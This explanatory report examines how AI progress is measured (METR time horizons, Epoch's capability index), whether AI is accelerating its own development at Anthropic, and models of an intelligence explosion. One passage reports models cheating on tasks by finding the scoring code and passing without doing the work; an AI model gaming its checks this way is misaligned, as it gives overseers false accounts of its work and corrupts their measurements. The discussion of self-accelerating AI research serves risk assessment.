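METR first released its method in a paper called *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Grading tasks by human working time puts a ten-second question and a day of programming on the same scale. The steps are:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score. The original set combined 66 fragments of a software developer's work, each lasting 1 to 30 seconds, with the RE-Bench research problems and a larger collection of software tasks called HCAST.
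2. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. Where it has no timing, it estimates one.
3. Each model attempts the tasks, which gives its success rate at each length.
4. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against the logarithm of task length, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line to the leading models. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

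In the fourth step, if t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / h)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The number b describes how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 2025 paper found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have these horizons at higher success rates:

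| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | about 30 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |

The last two rows are only extrapolations from the curve. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99% (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). The true time horizons could be even shorter. Fithian found that success rates barely change with task length below 30 minutes, so a model that fails 5% of half-hour tasks may fail nearly as many five-minute ones. His more flexible curve also predicted results held back from the fit better than METR's did.

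A 99% horizon would be difficult to measure, because one faulty task in a hundred would be enough to hide it. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 and rewrote the definitions of 40 more. METR says the problem was usually a confusing description, a scoring error, or an easy way to cheat.

### Three starting dates, three rates

The January revision, called Time Horizon 1.1, brought the set to 228 tasks. METR re-estimated 14 models on it and calculated the doubling time from three starting dates. The last column below uses each doubling time to project when the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours. The projections start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and METR put at 320 minutes, so the target is about five doublings away.

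| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One-month horizon, on the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

With the same tasks, starting model and target, the choice of starting date moves the answer by seventeen months. METR's new task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because it lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The first row looks stable partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

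In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The AI Futures Project gives the new task set as one reason. The shorter doubling times, along with several other changes, including a lower horizon requirement in Kokotajlo's forecast, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

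A single new model isn't enough to show which rate is right. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. By then, the slowest of the three trends implied a horizon of about 7 hours, and the fastest about 9. METR estimated 12 hours, but with a wide confidence interval that includes both figures. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, therefore argued in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

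A better reason to prefer the recent trend is that the way companies build AI has changed. In late 2024, they began to release reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) to work through a problem before answering. A trend that starts in 2019 averages over the old and new methods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 report that examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models.

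But a change of method could also produce a temporary boost. Companies at first used a small share of their computation for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it many times over in a year or two. They can't keep doing that once it takes up much of their total computation, so some analysts expected progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Public measurements through November 2026 show no slowdown, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

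### Where the measurements run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original calculation relied mostly on tasks that took people 8 hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR had human timings for only five of them. Few are much longer than 16 hours, which is why METR warns about horizons above that length.

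When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, a few results can greatly change its estimated horizon. Suppose it succeeds on eight of the ten longest tasks, all about 16 hours long. With a b of 0.6, the logistic curve then crosses 50% at 80 hours, beyond the longest task. With seven successes it would cross at 43 hours, and with nine at 205. A difference of two successes therefore changes the horizon almost fivefold, which is more than two doublings, or nine months of progress at the recent pace.

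Cheating makes this worse. A model may, for instance, find the code that scores its work and get a passing score without doing the task. In June 2026 METR reported a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half at four months each. Counting those runs as failures probably underrates the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do.

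The human timings are another source of error. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR used a very small sample of people, drawn from its own peers. If those people were twice as slow as real experts on every task, all the horizons would halve but the doubling time wouldn't change. The error would distort the trend only if it varied with task length. Suppose METR's people matched the experts on one-minute tasks but were four times too slow on 16-hour tasks, perhaps because they had to learn an unfamiliar program first. The range from one minute to 16 hours would then contain about eight doublings of expert time instead of ten, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be five.

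METR's November 2026 evaluations raise the upper limit of what it can measure by adding tasks that would take people far longer. Judging by Newsroom America's account, the human times for these tasks are estimates, which is understandable because timing several experts on a month-long project would cost several months of expert wages for one task. But this means the lengths of the longest tasks, which now matter most for the trend, are the least certain. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the update's title that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure.

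The update also tests judgement. Models had to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, and they scored the arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that models still improved exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference, because a company can automatically reward a model for code that runs or a valid proof but has no similar signal for a good choice of research direction.

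### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids human timings altogether. It collects many models' scores on many benchmarks and looks for the numbers that best explain all of them at once. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark k gets a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_k × (C_m − D_k)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Exam boards use similar statistical methods to compare students who took different exams. GPT-4 and a model from late 2026 may have no informative test in common, because the newer model gets nearly everything right on the old tests and GPT-4 gets nearly everything wrong on the new ones. Models released between them have informative scores on both kinds of test, which makes it possible to place GPT-4 and the newer model on the same scale.

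Under this formula, an index point has no fixed meaning in human terms. Adding 10 to every C and every D would leave every predicted score unchanged, because only the differences count. So would doubling every C and D and halving every a. The data therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Epoch AI sets both by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. A gain of 20 points is as large as the gap between those two models, as measured on these benchmarks.

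Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, so one point is roughly 25 days of recent progress. Extending that trend gives a date only if the forecaster has a target score, and nobody knows the score at which a company would prefer AI to its human researchers. Going from 170 to 180 may also be harder or easier than going from 140 to 150 was, and it may make more or less difference to what the model can do at work.

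Some people convert the index into time horizons. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that, among the models METR had tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.0 to 4.3 months, close to the four months other forecasters use. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the conversion is based on METR's own horizons and both measures use mostly tidy tasks that a computer can score, so they would probably share the same bias.

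Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If this refers to 50% success, as Naam's other figures suggest, it is close to the 36 hours that a 131-day doubling time, counted from Opus 4.5, implies for late November, and well below the 89-day trend's figure of about 90 hours. Todd's estimate would then favour the middle rate over the fastest, but he converted it from another scale, and nobody measured a model completing those tasks.

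OpenAI has since suggested a measure that needs no tasks, so no one has to write harder questions as models improve. In December 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, it published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely words to choose from. But a base model hasn't yet had the training that teaches it to reason and act, so the measure would miss much of what made progress faster after 2024. It is also even less directly related than the ECI to which jobs AI can do.

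### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's main objection is that none of these curves describes real work. He compares them with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures for its agents' success on research tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and in November OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method.

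Naam finds horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the METR trend would predict.

Naam attributes the gap to selection, since a benchmark needs tasks that a machine can mark. METR's 2025 paper listed other differences between its own tasks and real work. Few of the tasks require economical use of a limited resource, and very few involve a penalty for a mistake. Large gaps between benchmark scores and usefulness have occurred before. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most purposes.

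Part of the gap could come from differences in how fast the human programmers work. METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes. A specialist at OpenAI who works on the same code every day may be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam cites. A task that METR counts as two and a half hours could then appear in OpenAI's records as fifteen minutes. Correcting for the full factor of ten would shrink the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings. But ten is the upper end of that estimate, so the real correction is probably smaller.

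Failures that the model didn't cause also lower its 80% horizon. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks, and 15 are impossible as stated or fail because of broken tools. The agent then has to succeed on 80 of the other 85, or 94%, to reach 80% overall, and it may only be that reliable on very short tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for this, and writes that other reasonable allowances wouldn't change his conclusions much.

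His claim about growth is more important than the one about the level, because slower growth lengthens every remaining doubling. But OpenAI's own figures give two very different rates. They show success on tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% to 46% between March and October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rising from 13% to 35%. One can place the two groups at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's type of curve through them:

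| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| At 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | about 19 months |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The curve became flatter because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% row is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than any in the two groups. If the last success rate had been 33% instead of 35%, the October 80% figure would be 24 minutes. Naam's 16 minutes doesn't have this weakness, since he started from an 80% figure that OpenAI reported. The 50% row needs far less extrapolation, and it doesn't support the view that progress on real research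 work is slow.

Which success rate matters depends on how a company uses the agents. If a researcher can check the result in a few minutes, an agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks saves a lot of time. If agents have to build on each other's work without supervision, reliability matters much more. A ten-step task succeeds 11% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is therefore stronger evidence against early full automation than against a large speed-up of human researchers.

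The mix of tasks in OpenAI's records can also change from month to month. People give an assistant harder work as they come to trust it, which lowers its success rate even as the assistant improves. Conversely, if a team moved from an even split between monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing inference code (25%) to three-quarters monitoring, its overall success rate would rise from 52% to about 66% with no change in the model. OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more AI in October than in September, measured at list prices, so the mix of tasks probably changed too.

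METR gives successive models mostly the same tasks, which makes its data better for comparing models over time, but the data can't show how much of the improvement carries over to an ordinary week at an AI company. OpenAI's records cover that ordinary work, but only at one company and over less than a year, and the task lengths are estimates and the mix of tasks changes. Google's data covers a single period, so it can't show growth. Naam seems right that performance on real work lags far behind performance on benchmarks, even after a generous correction for expert speed, but how fast performance on real work is improving remains an open question. The missing evidence is a fixed sample of real research tasks, including messy ones, that a company gives to each new model and has outsiders grade.

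In METR's early data, models were 7 to 15 months behind on messier tasks. If that lag stayed constant, the forecast dates would be later but the trend would not slow. Naam's view requires the lag to be growing, and it gets some support from the fact that current models fail METR's judgement tasks. There has been only one round of those tasks, so nobody can yet say how fast models are improving on them.

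### Public models and the internal frontier

Laboratories withhold their strongest models for a while to test them, make them cheaper to run, or use them in their own research, so public charts leave them out. METR's study of Anthropic covered three such models, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

One of those models finished training in July 2026, according to The Indian Express, and was still unreleased in early November. At 14 to 15 ECI points a year, four months of progress is nearly five points, or about one doubling of the 80% horizon by Naam's conversion. If progress inside the company is twice as fast, the gap is about two doublings. A forecast of internal development that starts from the public chart would therefore be one or two doublings behind.

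A delay between developing models and releasing them distorts the measured rate of progress only if the length of the delay changes. If public models are always four months behind, the public trend has the right slope but runs four months late. If the delay grows from three months to six over a year, the public chart covers nine months of progress in twelve and shows three-quarters of the true rate. When a company releases a backlog of models and the delay shrinks, the chart overstates the rate. In 2026, leaders of several laboratories called for slowing the pace of AI, which makes an understated rate more likely if the companies respond by delaying releases more than research.

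Estimates of Anthropic's progress depend on whether they include unreleased models. The technical report for its model Haiku 5.5 put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 times because it included newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the internal models contradict that reading.

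The internal data is limited because it comes from one company and uses that company's own index. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow.

Companies also get more out of a model than their customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, suggests that they run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computation as an ordinary user. The figure is loose, but a company can certainly have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and keep the best answer. A public benchmark run with a normal amount of computation would not measure that gain, even if the model had been on sale for months.

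## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In October, the company's staff said that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures could all be accurate, because the first measures code output, the second self-reported productivity, and the third the pace of model improvement.

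A worker's uplift is how many times more productive they are with AI than without it. A company's research output is what it learns in a month that helps it build better models. The speed of improvement is how fast the models' capabilities rise on a scale such as AECI. The distance-over-rate formula uses only the speed of improvement. Uplift raises research output, which raises the speed of improvement, but much of the gain is lost between the first step and the last.

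### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code, and AI makes her coding eight times faster but doesn't speed up her reading, meetings or decisions about what to test. She would then do her whole job about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, she would do it only about 1.67 times as fast.

Her company also needs computers to run experiments on. Economists often model output with the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies labour and equipment, each raised to a power. If both powers are one half and the company gets no extra computers, its research output rises with the square root of her uplift.

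Better algorithms are also only one reason why models improve. Genewein and colleagues use growth rates of 3.75-fold a year for training computation and threefold a year for algorithms. At those rates, algorithms supply about 45% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The other 55% comes from computation, which faster coding doesn't increase.

| What speeds up | Calculation | How many times faster |
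|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Assumed | 8 |
| The researcher's whole job | 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) | 1.54 |
| The company's research output | √1.54 | 1.24 |
| Improvement in capabilities | 0.55 + 0.45 × 1.24 | 1.11 |

An eightfold gain in coding therefore makes capabilities improve 11% faster. The most doubtful assumption is the square root, which adjusts for how much a lack of computing power holds research back. If it never held research back, capabilities would improve 24% faster, and if computing power were the only limit, they would improve no faster than before.

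For capabilities to improve twice as fast while training computation grows at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast, which would take about ten times as much research labour as the company would otherwise have had. METR had a similar reason to doubt that it would find a large acceleration. It thought that, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computation, some other input would probably have to grow remarkably for that to happen. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

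### What eight times as much code implies

The researcher in the example codes eight times faster but merges only 1.54 times as much code, because each of her projects still needs the same mix of code and other work. At Anthropic, though, the amount of code rose eightfold. If its projects had kept their old mix, its researchers would be finishing eight times as many projects. More likely, people now write far more code for each idea, including tools and checks they would once have skipped.

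Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to work out what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. In every model, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output.

A Cobb-Douglas function can produce such a result. If coding has a weight of 0.4 in a researcher's output and the amount of other work she does stays the same, eight times the code multiplies her output by 2.3 (8^0.4). With a weight of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9. Both figures are higher than the 1.54 in the first example because, in this function, extra code can make up for other work that she can't speed up.

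The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If half of the new lines were padding, the real increase would be fourfold, and the uplift would be only 1.7 at a weight of 0.4. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him and that Claude, rather than another person, checked his mathematics.

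Larger claims about uplift need a clear definition, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict one. By this definition, Anthropic's uplift is four if it would be indifferent between its current situation and giving up all AI assistance in return for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour, whether coding, thinking or in meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

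### What staff say about their own productivity

The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. It is about double what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a gain in individual productivity is different from a speedup of the whole company.

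The figure is also an average, so a few enthusiasts can raise it. An earlier survey of heavy users at Anthropic, discussed in the forum thread *wunan's shortform*, had a median of two and a mean above three. People also judge their own speed badly. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

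Even an accurate report of productivity may count work of little value. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one researcher told METR people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Suppose that the value of ideas follows a bell curve and a team builds on the best one it tries. The best of ten ideas is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a hundred is about 2.5 better. With ten times as many experiments, the best idea would therefore be only 1.6 times as far above a typical one.

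The table below puts several values for uplift through the last two steps of the worked example.

| Uplift | Where the figure comes from | Research output | Speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Kwa's lower limit | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | The claim Redwood Research doubts | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 | Slack polls in October 2026 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

So a twelvefold uplift would be consistent with a doubled speed of improvement. That is awkward for anyone who accepts METR's doubling, attributes most of it to AI and dismisses the polls. One possible explanation is that labour matters more than the example assumes. If its exponent in the formula is 0.8, a doubling needs an uplift of only about four. AI may also save computation, by catching errors before an expensive run, or the benchmarks may exaggerate how much faster the models are improving.

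### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training computation, and records of headcount, code and spending on AI agents. It also saw Anthropic's own data on how efficient its algorithms had become.

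METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores. Three of these models appear in the assessment as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to Brinsa, METR placed unreleased models on the timeline by the date when most employees could use them.

These are the main results, each compared with Anthropic's earlier pace:

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
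| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this judgement, which is based partly on evidence that METR could not publish.

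The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how the benchmark tasks' difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption alone can produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Difficulty matters so much because index points have no fixed size, and Anthropic's newer models score higher than its older ones. If a point near the top represented about half as much progress as a point lower down, the 1.9-fold acceleration would disappear. METR found that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so there is no statistical reason to prefer 1.9 to 1.3.

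### A slow start, or a single jump

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier pace was unusually slow, or that it only looks slow. If it only looks slow, the true pace before October 2025 would have to be about 36% faster than AECI shows to reduce 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier progress. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If so, adding the competitors' scores could hide a real acceleration.

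Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks. The comparison may also be uneven because METR had scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but presumably not for other companies' unreleased models, so the all-developer trend may miss some of the competitors' latest progress.

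It is also unclear whether the trend has changed at all. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 20 in the last year. The pace may have doubled, or a single unusually good model may have added 10 points on top of the usual 10. The expected gain for the following year is 20 points if the pace doubled, but only 10 if one model caused the jump.

Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than the Opus line, so Forecasting AI Futures thought that Anthropic might have used more training computation than its trend implied. If so, progress would slow down again once computation returned to its trend. METR, which had the internal figures, is confident that training computation didn't start to grow faster. Its growth still contributed to progress, but at the old pace, so it can't explain the acceleration.

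Models 2, 3 and 4 also make a single jump less likely, because scores kept rising quickly after Mythos. But these are only three models from one company over a few months, and the best models already score nearly as high as the benchmarks allow. A few more generations of improvement at the same pace would be better evidence than any reanalysis of the existing scores.

METR cautions that the focus on easily graded tasks may exaggerate the acceleration, but it also lists signs that AECI has at times understated how fast the models' real-world effect was growing. This focus therefore makes the estimate less certain, but not clearly too high.

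### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It argues this partly by elimination, since the pace could double only if some input had grown unusually fast, and METR had ruled out training computation. AI use grew enormously over the same period, and staff described large gains from it. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, and thought AI's contribution had increased over time.

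Ruling out other causes shows that AI caused the acceleration only if the list of those causes is complete. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One of them could be a temporary boost from reinforcement learning.

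The 80% can be used to estimate AI-driven acceleration, meaning how many times faster capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. If the old pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI supplies 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress at 1.2 without AI's added help. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. With a current pace of 1.3, the acceleration would be about 1.2 times, and with a current pace of 3, about 2.1 times.

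That estimate slightly understates AI's contribution, because Anthropic's researchers already used AI during the baseline period. If AI made progress 10% faster during that period, the estimate rises from 1.7 to about 1.8. Progress can therefore be twice as fast as in the past but less than twice as fast as at a company without AI. People who quote the assessment often confuse these two comparisons.

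AI still mostly assists human researchers, who do most of the job themselves, as in the worked example. If AI could take over choosing and interpreting experiments, the 60% of the researcher's week that stayed slow would start to shrink, and her uplift could exceed 1.67.

### Why METR saw no clear bottleneck

The acceleration could stop before then if researchers run short of computing power or useful training data. They may set up an experiment in an hour, for example, and then wait weeks for computers to run it on. METR looked for significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computation for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months.

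That finding is weaker than it may sound. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has no confidence in its current view. A shortage can also slow research a great deal without stopping it. In the worked example, a fixed number of computers reduces a twelvefold uplift to a 3.5-fold gain in research output, but progress doesn't stop at any point.

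METR concludes that there is a significant risk of still faster acceleration. Whether better AI would speed up its own development enough to sustain the process is a separate question, which depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's data on past algorithmic progress would help answer it, but Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of that progress and the details of the bottlenecks.

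### Evidence the public can't see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR says the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

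McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, explained the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible if the assessment is right, since a method that doubles one laboratory's pace would be valuable to all of them. But it also means that outsiders will get the least evidence when acceleration is greatest.

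Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. The METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and most of them came to believe in one after seeing the data, which is some evidence for this. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, so the redacted evidence doesn't seem decisive.

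There are also ordinary reasons for caution. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computation between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed all this itself, which is evidence of its honesty, but the disclosures don't allow others to repeat the analysis.

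McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require.

### Thresholds for self-acceleration

The policy is one reason the difference between 1.7 and 2 gets so much attention. In its risk reports, Anthropic assesses whether its models could dangerously accelerate or automate research, and METR has reviewed those assessments.

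In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Later tests and the absence of any public sign that the model was automating research in an important field persuaded it to agree. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one.

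By August the argument was harder to make, because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best tests. The company rated the risk "low", but with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

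METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a value above two plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

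Later estimates left the question open. Mowshowitz writes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not part of the team at Anthropic, compared her colleagues' assessment with Anthropic's scaling policy and concluded that the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

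The AECI estimate has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the company is above or below the threshold of two. The answer also depends on whether one compares today's pace with the past or with what it would be without AI. A sharp threshold works badly with such a rough measure because the company can defend either answer. METR's suggestion of saying "roughly two" is therefore sensible, especially since the safeguards a company needs at 1.9 can hardly differ much from those it needs at 2.1.

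OpenAI uses different measures in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement, which is an uplift threshold, if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level requires either an AI research scientist better than humans or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to produce. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a fivefold pace would take nearly a hundred times the research labour, so a company could spend a long time between the two levels.

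A threshold based on uplift can give an early warning, but it relies on the kind of reports that METR considers weak. A threshold based on the pace of progress measures something closer to the danger, but a company needs data from several models over many months to detect a change in pace. If its models improve twice as fast for a year before the company is sure, they will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

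## From automated research to strongly superhuman AI

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index cover years in which people did most of the research at AI companies. Once AI does that research, every improvement in software also enlarges the research workforce, so past rates of progress no longer reliably predict future progress. Forecasters therefore model the period between automated research and strongly superhuman AI separately. Its length depends mostly on whether the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

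### The feedback equation

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let S be a company's software level. If S doubles, the company needs half as much computation for the same result, so it can run twice as many AI workers on the same chips. The growth rate of S is

(dS/dt) / S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much adding effort speeds up progress. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is lower, the speedup is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. With a fixed human staff and a b of 0.8, each doubling of S would take 1.74 times as long as the one before.

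If AI supplies all the effort, R rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

(dS/dt) / S = c × S^(a−b)

Progress now speeds up if a/b is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the last. The table starts from an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The estimate comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

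| a | b | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 times as long | 26 months | 33 months |
| 1 | 1 | Equally long | 45 months | 7.5 years |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.15 times as long | 7.6 years | 38 years |

A small change in b therefore changes the result from three years to four decades. In the first row, all the doublings together take less than eight times as long as the first one, however many there are, because 1 / (1 − 0.87) is about 7.7. Taken literally, this means S would become infinite within three years.

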